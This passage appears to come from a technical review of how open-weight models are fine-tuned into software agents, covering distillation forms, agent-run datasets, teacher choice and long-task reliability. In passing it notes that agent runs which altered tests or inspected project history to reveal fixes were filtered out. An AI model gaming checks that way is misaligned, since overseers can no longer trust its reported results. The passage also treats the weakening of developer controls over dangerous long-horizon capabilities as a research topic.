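The 0.4% score on SWE-bench Verified is two tasks out of 500. All three specialised reasoning models got this score, with no measured variation between runs, so the two tasks they passed may need little or no real repair.

These models also failed at function calling, which involves much less work than long tasks, so a lack of skill at long tasks cannot be the whole explanation. Trouble with the format is a more likely cause of the function-calling failures. The choice of harness matters even for Qwen3-8B. On a 100-task selection from SWE-bench Verified, it solved 5.3% in Terminus 2 and 13.7% in its best harness.

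Long traces could also use up a model's token allowance before it issues a command. The tests by Raoof and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens of context and 16,000 of output, whereas DeepSeek had let its models write at least 32,000 tokens for a single answer during RL. *Budget Internalization* (2026) shows how much unfinished traces can lower scores, using Qwen3.5-4B on GPQA Diamond with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. When the test program cut off the reasoning at the limit and made the model answer, accuracy rose by 56.2 points, so the model could answer many of the questions it had appeared to fail.

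Scores near zero therefore tell us little about what these models could learn to do as agents. They also don't show that training on reasoning made the models worse, because the comparison doesn't include the models they were built from.

Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B allow a better comparison. The Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version does not. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) lists both at 22.0% on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness, and lists the Coder version, which Alibaba specialised for programming, at 51.6%. At this size, post-training for reasoning gave no visible advantage in repairing software, while the version post-trained for programming scored almost 30 points higher.

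Reasoning training did not prevent later improvement either. Ahmad and colleagues, at Nvidia, fine-tuned the Thinking version on agent runs with written-out thinking and the Instruct version on runs without it. In a multilingual version of OpenHands, the Thinking version reached 51.8% and the Instruct version 56.0%. In a similar version of SWE-agent, the Thinking version did better, with 55.3% to the Instruct version's 53.2%. A reasoning model with a low agent score can evidently improve by about 30 points, but so can the version without reasoning training.

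### Agent runs with and without thinking

These experiments used Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of 207,489 agent runs released in 2026. The tasks come from about 20,000 real code changes in nine programming languages. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 produced the runs with thinking, and Qwen3.5-122B produced those without. The team removed runs that hit the step limit, altered the tests or inspected the project's history in ways that could reveal the fix, but kept runs that failed to solve the task.

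Ahmad and colleagues trained the Coder version on each half of the collection separately and on both together. The model trained on both can work with thinking on or off. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in other programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks meant to require longer work.

| Training runs | Thinking in the test | Verified, SWE-agent | Verified, OpenHands | Multilingual, SWE-agent | Pro, SWE-agent |
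|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | On | 56.3% | 55.8% | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| Without thinking | Off | 60.6% | 57.0% | 51.3% | 34.3% |
| Both | On | 59.3% | 59.1% | 47.6% | 33.4% |
| Both | Off | 61.7% | 60.2% | 57.1% | 36.8% |

Before this training, the Coder version scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified in the same OpenHands setup, 33.5% on Multilingual and 28.4% on Pro. The largest like-for-like gain on Verified was 10.2 points, to 60.2%, with thinking switched off. Training only on runs without any thinking raised the score by 7 points.

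Switching thinking on lowered the combined model's scores in every column by 1 to 9.5 points, even though the weights were the same. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that models need more training before their internal reasoning helps. The switch may also make the student imitate a different teacher, because all the thinking examples came from MiniMax-M2.5. The two modes also used different sampling settings.

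Adding the thinking runs to the others raised the scores with thinking off by 1.1 points on Verified in SWE-agent and 5.8 on Multilingual. But it also roughly doubled the amount of data and added a second teacher, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those changes from that of the reasoning text. Doing so would require training on the same runs with the thinking removed.

The variety of the data mattered more. With thinking off, a model trained only on the Python runs solved 43.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual, while one trained on all nine languages solved 57.1%. Removing the failed runs lowered the score to 49.6%. Failed runs may contain useful examples of how to explore a project, but the filtered set was also much smaller because the whole collection had only 65,244 successful runs.

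The thinking in these runs was also brief. In OpenHands, the average turn had 313 tokens with thinking and 288 without, so the result is weak evidence about traces as long as R1's. Runs without a marked thinking section can also contain reasoning, because many harnesses require an analysis or a plan at each step. The best 8-billion-parameter model from Raoof and colleagues, trained with both SFT and RL, wrote about 65 tokens of marked thinking per run, out of roughly 6,500 in total. An agent can improve greatly without long traces, but these results don't show what R1-style traces would add to a model that already works well in its harness.

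### Bringing out a skill or teaching one

Researchers dispute how 1,000 examples could nearly double an AIME score. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model's original training data already contained a large amount of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as part of its own work, states more firmly that the ability is latent in the pretrained weights. DeepSeek likewise concluded from its RL results that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. It noted that V3-Base's training data included a large amount of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models.

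Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes the general case for this view. It compares a pretrained model to a Formula 1 car that its team makes faster over a season without changing the chassis or engine. It cites a small open model whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

The details of s1 support the elicitation view. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers were correct by the team's own grading, so the model can hardly have improved by memorising solutions. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for the selected 1,000. If the model had been learning new mathematics from the examples, 59 times as many should have raised its score by more. But the test had only 30 problems, too few to settle this, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 points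 worse to 20 points better for the full set.

The result depended on which examples were used. Training on a thousand examples chosen at random gave a score of 36.7%, and training on a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as before training. Even if the model already had the ability, bringing it out took difficult questions with long reasoning traces.

Those who think post-training teaches skills can point to gains that continue with much more data. Interconnects cites OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset on which scores kept improving up to 14.3 million examples. It also cites a paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which found that post-training can teach new skills. Interconnects replies that most of the mathematical improvement came early, and that RL on a few thousand problems reached higher scores than millions of worked solutions, but concedes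 that it is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new to a model. R1's distilled model scored 22.6 points higher on AIME than s1 without budget forcing. This fits the view that post-training teaches skills, but the distilled model had a different teacher as well as 800 times the data. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they fine-tuned to make s1. They had it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below s1. This does not refute the elicitation view, because a correct answer that appears only a few times in 64 can be outvoted by a more common wrong answer. Counting the problems the model solves at least once before fine-tuning would be a better test.

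The two views differ on how much a released model can still improve. If fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has, the original training sets the limit, and a small set of well-chosen examples should get the model most of the way there. Outsiders could then raise the score with a small fine-tuning run, but the developer could do the same before release and get a fair estimate of the limit. If fine-tuning teaches new abilities, the possible improvement depends on data that people may collect after release. A small run by the developer would underestimate it, and the largest gains would go to whoever had good examples of the skill.

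Agent training so far looks less like switching on an existing ability than s1's training does. When Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000, 31,600 and 100,000 runs, it solved 24.3%, 26.3% and 39.7% of their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Elicitation could still account for part of the last increase, since working habits may take more examples to establish than a style of reasoning does, and the larger sets also contained more varied task descriptions. But a developer that had stopped at 31,600 runs because the score had barely risen would have missed a gain of 13 percentage points.

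## Learning from a stronger model

Most of the recorded runs and reasoning traces described so far came from a stronger model (the teacher) than the one that learned from them (the student). Besides using the teacher's finished text, a trainer with enough access can use the probabilities the teacher assigns to each word, or have the teacher score the student's own attempts. These forms of distillation differ in the access they need and in how well they prepare a student for long tasks.

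### Three forms of distillation

Copying the teacher's text needs the least access. Let c be the context, meaning everything earlier in the run. Write π_T(v | c) for the probability that the teacher produces token v next, and π_S(v | c) for the student's probability. The loss is the cross-entropy on text y sampled from the teacher:

L = −E[ Σ log π_S(y_t | c_t) ].

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, averaged over the teacher's runs. It requires only the text of those runs, which the trainer may have downloaded long after someone else recorded it.

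In the second form, the student matches the teacher's token probabilities. At each position, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, including those it did not write. The student minimises the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(π_T ‖ π_S) = Σ_v π_T(v | c) log [π_T(v | c) / π_S(v | c)].

On the teacher's runs, this loss has the same target as copying, because on average the two differ only by an amount that the student can't change. But the probabilities carry more information per run. If the teacher is equally likely to test an import or read the source code, one recorded run shows only one choice, while the probabilities show both. The trainer needs either the teacher's weights or a service that returns the probabilities. The method is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

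In on-policy distillation, the student produces the run and the teacher scores it. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) gives the usual objective for agents, a reverse KL divergence summed over the turns of the student's own runs:

L = E[ Σ KL(π_S(· | c_t) ‖ π_T(· | c_t)) ].

The teacher has to be available throughout training, because the contexts it scores don't exist until the student has acted. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) lists forward KL as an alternative on the same runs, so the trainer can choose the direction of the divergence separately from whose runs to use.

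The direction matters when a small student cannot match its teacher exactly. Suppose the `shapes` package has just installed without errors, and treat each possible next action as a single token. With invented probabilities:

| | Test the import | Read the source | Declare the task complete | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
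| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favours student A, which uses both of the teacher's options but stops too early 30% of the time. Reverse KL favours student B, which almost always picks the same option but rarely does anything the teacher would avoid. Student B is better for an agent that needs only one way to reach a solution.

*Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) turns the reverse KL into a reward for reinforcement learning. Each token the student writes receives

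A_t = log π_T(y_t | c_t) − log π_S(y_t | c_t).

If student A declares the task complete, A_t is log(0.01/0.30), or about −3.4. If it tests the import, A_t is about +0.4. This method gives every token its own number, even in a failed attempt, whereas the RL method of Raoof and colleagues gave each attempt a single number and gave no signal when all eight attempts at a task failed. According to the paper, the student should still perform adequately before this training starts. The method also uses several teachers, each scoring the student on the kind of task that teacher does best.

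### Mistakes the teacher never made

A student that learns by copying a teacher's runs is unprepared for its own mistakes. Suppose the student is repairing `shapes` and replaces `np.int` everywhere, including inside `np.int64`, which breaks lines that used to work. If the teacher always made this replacement correctly, its runs contain no examples of undoing the damage.

This gap in the training data does more harm on longer tasks. Suppose a student has a 1% chance at each step of entering a situation its training data doesn't cover, and never recovers. Doubling the task from 50 to 100 steps then more than triples the average number of steps it spends in such situations, from 11 to 37. If it instead recovered after one step, the average would only double, from half a step to one.

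In on-policy distillation, the teacher evaluates the student's actions in situations the student itself has reached. After the student makes a bad replacement, a good teacher gives a high probability to commands that inspect or reverse the change, and training makes the student more likely to use them. The method needs a working environment and a running teacher during training, neither of which copying requires.

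The teacher's judgement can also become less reliable as a run goes on. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* reports that the student's text became steadily less predictable to the teacher over a run, and that longer training did not fix this. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) explains that an early mistake changes the environment and every later observation, which can lead to situations the teacher judges less reliably. The teacher's scores are therefore least trustworthy late in a run, when a long task may still succeed or fail.

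Researchers have proposed several remedies. *SAGE-OPD* determines turn by turn whether to use the teacher's signal and how much weight to give it. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* adopts a curriculum from an earlier method, TCOD. The curriculum replays most of a successful run and has the student complete only the last few turns, then gradually leaves more of the run to the student. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) adjusts the weight of each turn according to the outcome of the run, which makes sense because a student can depart from its teacher's choices and still succeed. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher is also given a reference solution, so that its probabilities favour a correct path. The need for these remedies suggests that the plain method is not yet dependable on long runs.

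Reinforcement learning offers clearer evidence that practice on a student's own runs adds something to copying. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight Alibaba model, to carry out machine-learning projects. They tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and counted how often it earned a medal:

| Training so far | Medal rate |
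|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Copying general coding and tool-use runs | 47.0% |
| Copying teacher runs on machine-learning and scientific tasks | 62.1% |
| RL on the model's own runs | 72.7% |

After each experiment, the RL stage rewarded or penalised the decisions the model had made since the previous experiment. Two more conventional RL methods that judged each run as a whole lowered the medal rate to 56.1% and 60.6%. The model's own runs therefore helped only when the feedback applied to nearby decisions. A teacher's token-by-token scores are attractive for the same reason. With 22 competitions, each one accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the medal rate, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

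### The strongest model was the worst teacher

A better agent does not necessarily produce better training examples. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers by training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs from each, using the same mixture of tasks for every teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed OpenAI model, was the strongest of the five on the benchmarks. The table shows the students' and teachers' scores where the team measured both. The SWE-bench scores cover 100 tasks that the team selected.

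| Teacher | Teacher on SWE-bench | Student on SWE-bench | Teacher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Student on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 64.7% | 28.0% | 32.7% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 33.3% | 40.1% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 | 70.0% | 33.0% | 46.1% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | – | 26.0% | – | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 21.7% | – | 3.8% |

Training with GPT-5.3-Codex as the teacher still improved the student, which had scored 5.3% and 1.5% on the two benchmarks before training. But this student scored lower than the students of the other teachers on both benchmarks, and also on OpenThoughts-TBLite, where it scored 10.4% and the others scored 14% to 18%.

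GLM-4.7's first place is much less secure. Raoof and colleagues ranked the teachers by a standardised average of the three benchmarks, but Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 come out slightly ahead on a plain average. Those two models produced better students for software repair, while GLM-4.7 produced a better one for TBLite. GLM-5 outscored GLM-4.7 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench, yet its student did no better. Above a certain level, a stronger teacher made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter student.

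Raoof and colleagues do not explain why GPT-5.3-Codex did so badly as a teacher, but their other results suggest a reason. They compared the teachers before adding the filter that removed runs of fewer than five turns. If GPT-5.3-Codex often finished in few turns, its training set contained more of the short runs that later proved least useful. A very capable model may also go straight to the right file without writing out the reasoning that led there, and *From Patches to Trajectories* found that such unsupported steps make training runs less useful. In addition, a closed service may return less of the model's reasoning than an open-weight model writes out. Training on sets with equal numbers of turns and tokens from each teacher would test the first explanation.

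The comparison covers only one student model, one harness and 10,000 runs per teacher, so a larger student might learn more from GPT-5.3-Codex. But it does show that access to the strongest closed model doesn't guarantee an advantage.

### Teaching without running the code

Building working environments is one of the main obstacles to collecting agent runs, and many real projects are too difficult to install. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (April 2026) showed that a teacher model can provide much of the training without running the code it repairs.

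The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight Alibaba model. In the OpenHands harness, it solved 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified when it could run code and 59.4% when it could only read and edit files. Its runs where it couldn't execute code should therefore contain a lot of sound debugging, even though they weren't checked with tests.

For the first stage, called SWE-ZERO, the team gave the teacher about 180,000 tasks from more than 3,500 Python projects. Every task used the same generic container, with none of the project's own software installed. The teacher made three to five attempts at each task. The team threw out the 35% of runs in which the teacher tried to execute code anyway, along with runs that reached the step limit, changed nothing, edited the test files or repeatedly misused the tools. They kept two runs for each of 150,000 tasks, or 300,000 in all. With no tests to run or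 error messages to read, the teacher produced runs about 40% shorter than ordinary ones.

The second stage, SWE-HERO, used 13,000 runs in environments where the code worked, so the teacher could reproduce a bug and test its repair. The set was small enough that the team kept failed runs too. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on the two sets in turn:

| Student | SWE-bench Verified after the first stage | After both stages |
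|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 46.8% | 52.7% |
| 14 billion | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| 32 billion | 57.5% | 62.2% |

Other teams measured 7% to 10% for the 32-billion-parameter model in OpenHands before fine-tuning. When Ludwig and colleagues trained it on the 13,000 ordinary runs alone, it scored 55.7%. Adding the 300,000 runs without execution raised the score by 6.5 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, adding those runs raised it from 30.8% to 44.1%, even though every training run was in Python.

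The larger gain in unfamiliar languages suggests that the first stage taught general ways to find and repair faults. The experiment can't show whether the gain came from the greater variety of projects or from having over twenty times as many runs. A smaller trial suggests that adding tasks has diminishing returns. When the team increased the first-stage tasks for the 14-billion-parameter model from 4,000 to 150,000, its score rose from 42.1% to 49.1%, with the fastest gains below 32,000 tasks.

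Testing a fix seems harder to teach than writing one. Being able to run code added 10.2 points to the teacher's score on SWE-bench Verified but only 4.5 to the 32-billion-parameter student's. When neither could run code, the student scored less than two points below the teacher. This fits the training data, in which runs without code execution far outnumbered runs with it.

### Solving old tasks again

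Public collections contain many agent runs by older or weaker models. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, tested whether a student should copy these runs or new attempts at the same tasks by a better teacher.

A new attempt at a task requires the files the first agent worked on, but a public collection may hold only the record of the run. This record shows the contents of the files the agent opened and the changes it made to them. Wu and colleagues replayed these operations and restored each file to its earliest visible state, so that the workspace no longer contained the solution. An agent then filled in missing files and dependencies without doing the task itself. This raised the average number of files in a terminal workspace from 2.9 to 22.4. A model acting as a judge found 93.5% of the completed terminal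 workspaces adequate for their tasks, compared with 40.2% after replay alone.

The team then had Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the student, solve the recovered tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on either 35,800 original runs or the same number of new ones, without removing failures from the new set, and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Training data | Claude Code harness | Terminus 2 harness | Average |
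|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| Original runs | 33.0% | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| New runs by Qwen3.7-Max | 51.3% | 52.9% | 52.1% |

Training the student, Qwen3.5-27B, to imitate the original runs lowered its score by 10 points. The model was already a fairly good agent, and imitation probably replaced some of its behaviors with worse ones. Training on the new runs gave a score 15 points higher than training on the original ones.

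That difference has at least two causes, a stronger teacher and a rebuilt environment. To help separate them, we can look at another of the team's experiments, in which Qwen3.7-Max solved the tasks in the incomplete workspaces and its student scored 48.7% in Terminus 2. The new teacher therefore added about 8 points over the original runs, and completing the workspaces added about 4 more. Repeated tests of one model varied by up to 4 points, so the gain from completing the workspaces is uncertain. The team did not have the original agents retry the tasks in the rebuilt workspaces, which would show how much a fresh attempt helps without a better teacher.

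Wu and colleagues also had a model invent new tasks for the rebuilt workspaces and write tests for the solutions. Some tasks required the agent to study one project and add a missing feature to another. Qwen3.7-Max solved 49.2% of these, compared with 72.3% of tasks within one project. Training on 3,500 successful runs on the harder tasks brought the student to 55.4%, almost the same as training on 25,400 runs on the easier ones (56.4%). For the easier tasks, doubling the number of workspaces raised the score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second task or a second solution in each existing workspace raised it by less than a point. These differences are also within the variation between tests, but they agree with Raoof and colleagues' finding that repeating the same tasks soon stops helping.

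The full mixture of new tasks, about 32,000 runs, raised the student's score in Terminus 2 from 46.2% to 58.1%.

### Whether the teacher's level caps the student's

In each of these projects, the student still scored below its teacher after training. The table gives each student's score before and after training on its teacher's runs. For the GLM-4.7 rows, Raoof and colleagues took each model's best result across harnesses. The starting score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also comes from their tests, so the gain in that row is approximate.

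| Student and teacher | Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 26.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-bench Verified | 10.0% | 62.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.7-Max | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.7-Max | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.2% | 58.1% | 74.5% |

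The two older students closed 70% to 90% of the gap with their teachers, while Qwen3.5-27B, which started as a much better agent, closed about 40%. One possible explanation is that early gains come mostly from learning the format and basic habits, and a newer model has less of this left to learn. The projects also used different tasks and amounts of data, which may explain some of the difference.

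The SWE-HERO results suggest that size was not the main limit on the larger student models. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 8 points, but going from 14 to 32 billion added only 1.4, and the score levelled off about 7 points below the teacher's. Ludwig and colleagues expect the teacher to partly determine how well a student can perform.

A trainer can weaken this limit by choosing what the student copies. Rejection sampling removes the teacher's failures, so the training set is better than the teacher's average run. Du and colleagues also trimmed runs in which the teacher found a good solution and then made it substantially worse, keeping only the part up to its best submission. A student that learned perfectly from such data could outperform its teacher's typical attempt, although none of the students in the table did.

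Reinforcement learning (RL) can in principle take a student past its teacher, because the reward comes from the task. Du and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on runs mainly from GLM-5.2, then used RL to raise its medal rate from 62.1% to 72.7%. They did not publish GLM-5.2's medal rate, so it is unclear whether the student overtook it. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the student's 72.7% in their harness but scored higher in Claude Code, 77.3% to 69.7%.

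### The supply of teachers

The early projects SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and s1 depended on closed models as teachers. By 2026, Raoof, Ludwig, Du and their colleagues relied mainly on open-weight teachers, as did Open-SWE-Traces. These later projects reached higher scores, though often with newer student models and far more data.

A company that offers a model only as a service controls what others can learn from it. The company can limit how much text a customer collects, withhold token probabilities and reasoning traces, refuse to produce runs on dangerous tasks, or retire the model. Once it publishes a teacher's weights, it can do none of this to copies already downloaded. Open weights also make all three forms of distillation possible, since anyone who runs the teacher can read its probabilities and have it score a student's attempts.

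Published runs add to the supply of training data, and training on them requires no access to the teacher. Raoof and colleagues released their 100,000 training runs, and Ludwig and colleagues released the data from both of their stages. Old runs may stay useful as models improve, because *Terminal-Universe* offers a way to turn them back into tasks for a stronger teacher.

Restricting access to closed models can still stop people from distilling skills that no open-weight model has, but only until an open-weight model that can teach those skills is released. People who download a model can fine-tune it with teachers published after its release, as well as those available to its developer beforehand.

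## Extending the gains to long tasks

Most of the dangerous capabilities that testers look for, such as breaking into a network or keeping an agent running without its operators, involve long projects with many dependent steps. A fine-tuned model that repairs single bugs more reliably may still fail at such a project, but simple arithmetic suggests that small gains in reliability at each step could greatly improve its chances. Researchers have begun to test this prediction and to train open-weight models on much longer runs.

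### Why small gains per step matter

Under the assumptions of the earlier 50-step example, in which steps succeed independently and one mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length H at which the agent succeeds with probability s:

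H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Longest task completed at least half the time | Longest task completed at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 steps | 44 steps |

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the task length a model completes half the time is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a point, which a tester could easily dismiss as noise.

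The calculation can also allow for recovery from errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but later repairs four out of five of them. Only 1% of its steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, so it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, if we ignore the extra steps that repairs take. Learning to check one's work, as in the `shapes` example, can therefore help as much as making fewer mistakes.

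### Whether errors come at a constant rate

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

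Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the context alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the team inserted more wrong totals, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suspect that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but models that wrote out their reasoning first were not. If their explanation is right, training on runs in which an agent makes a mistake and then repairs it should be especially useful.

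The evidence from realistic tasks is harder to interpret. METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

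Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. At that value, an agent completes about 35% of tasks twice as long as its time horizon, compared with 25% if k = 1.

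But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like this can arise even if the failure rate never falls during any task. In an invented example, an agent is good at half of all tasks and bad at the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Its time horizon is four hours for the tasks it is good at and 15 minutes for the others. Overall, it completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 20% of two-hour tasks (45% squared). The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on two-hour tasks come from the group the agent is good at.

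Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the same as the chance that one run would succeed if its failure rate were twice as high throughout. If the failure rate is constant, doubling it has the same effect as doubling the task's length. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, which is also the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. If the failure rate fell during a task, a single run's success rate would reach 36% only on tasks longer than two hours.

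Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, this result disappeared when Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption.

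However, failures clearly cluster in particular tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes were independent. An agent that fails a task every time may lack something specific that a small gain in general reliability won't supply. The formula pⁿ therefore explains why small gains can matter, but it can't predict a model's score on long tasks from its score on short ones.

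### Fitting long runs into training

A long run may not fit into a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a way to train on such runs. Its main benchmark was PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper and a judge model scores the agent's code against a detailed checklist. A full attempt can take around 12 hours.

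The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce thousands of runs on papers from three major conferences and cut each run into overlapping pieces. Every piece starts with the task and the part of the run in which the agent read the paper, followed by as many later turns as fit. For example, if a run has 700 turns and the window has room for this opening and 200 more turns, an overlap of 50 turns gives pieces covering turns 1–200, 151–350, 301–500, 451–650 and 601–700. Without the fixed opening, the later pieces would train the student to continue work without seeing its purpose. Because the pieces overlap, the turns just after a cut appear with some of their recent history.

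RL on 12-hour attempts would be too slow, so the team first stopped each attempt after two hours, later after four, and finally after six. The judge scored the code the agent had written by then.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General training, including coding and search | 38.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the split runs | 55.9 |
| RL with a two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| RL with a four-hour limit | 58.7 |
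| RL with a six-hour limit | 62.6 |

The student, a model with 106 billion parameters, scored about 7 points below its teacher's 69.8. Training on the split runs also lengthened its average attempt from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9.

The 17-point gain from the split runs reflects both the new data and the method of splitting. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues would have had to train on the same runs without the fixed opening, or on only the first part of each run. The starting score of 38.6 was measured after their own general training, so it isn't the score of a released model.

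The skill carried over only slightly to other work, and each of the gains could be due to chance. The team compared the final model with the version that had only supervised fine-tuning, which shows what RL on research papers added. The number of tasks solved rose from 304 to 314 of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 of 48 hard tasks in Terminal-Bench, and from 15 to 23 of 300 in the security benchmark SEC-bench.

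A model may also make poor use of a long context even when it fits in the window. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the raw version of Qwen3-14B on examples of agent work and conversation. The resulting model scored lower than Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen3-14B on three of five tests of long-context use, though one gap was only half a point. The team got better results by training the raw model on 40 billion tokens before fine-tuning it. A quarter of those tokens were questions built from agent runs, such as what a file contained after a series of edits. The team tried three kinds of question separately, and each produced a model that beat the directly fine-tuned one on all 12 agent benchmarks.

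Forty billion tokens is nearly 300 times the text in Raoof and colleagues' sets of roughly 10,000 agent runs. A recently released model may not need this stage, because its developer has already trained it to handle long contexts. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, can process 262,144 tokens at once, enough to fit many long runs in full.

### Finding tasks that need sustained work

Long runs also require tasks that can't be finished quickly. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) takes them from the history of software projects. Developers usually submit code changes as pull requests, and later requests often fix or extend earlier ones. The team assembled chains of up to five related requests from nine large projects and had an agent work through each chain in order. The agent started each stage with its own code from the previous one, so any mistakes in that code carried over.

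GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from Z.AI, produced the runs. It also scored each result against the developers' real change, and the team kept only runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. This left 239 runs, averaging 116 tool calls and 85,000 tokens each. The team then trained GLM-4.6 on its own highest-scoring runs instead of those of a stronger model. The table compares these runs with other training sets. Toolathlon tests the use of many different tools, and the average in the table covers six benchmark scores.

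| Training runs for GLM-4.6 | Number of runs | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.8% | 15.7% | 44.1% |
| Chains of related changes | 239 | 63.2% | 23.1% | 47.5% |
| Chains of changes made around the same time | 600 | 61.6% | 21.3% | 42.5% |
| Single changes | 2,786 | 16.6% | 12.0% | 31.5% |
| SWE-smith | 66,000 | 40.4% | 9.3% | 37.3% |

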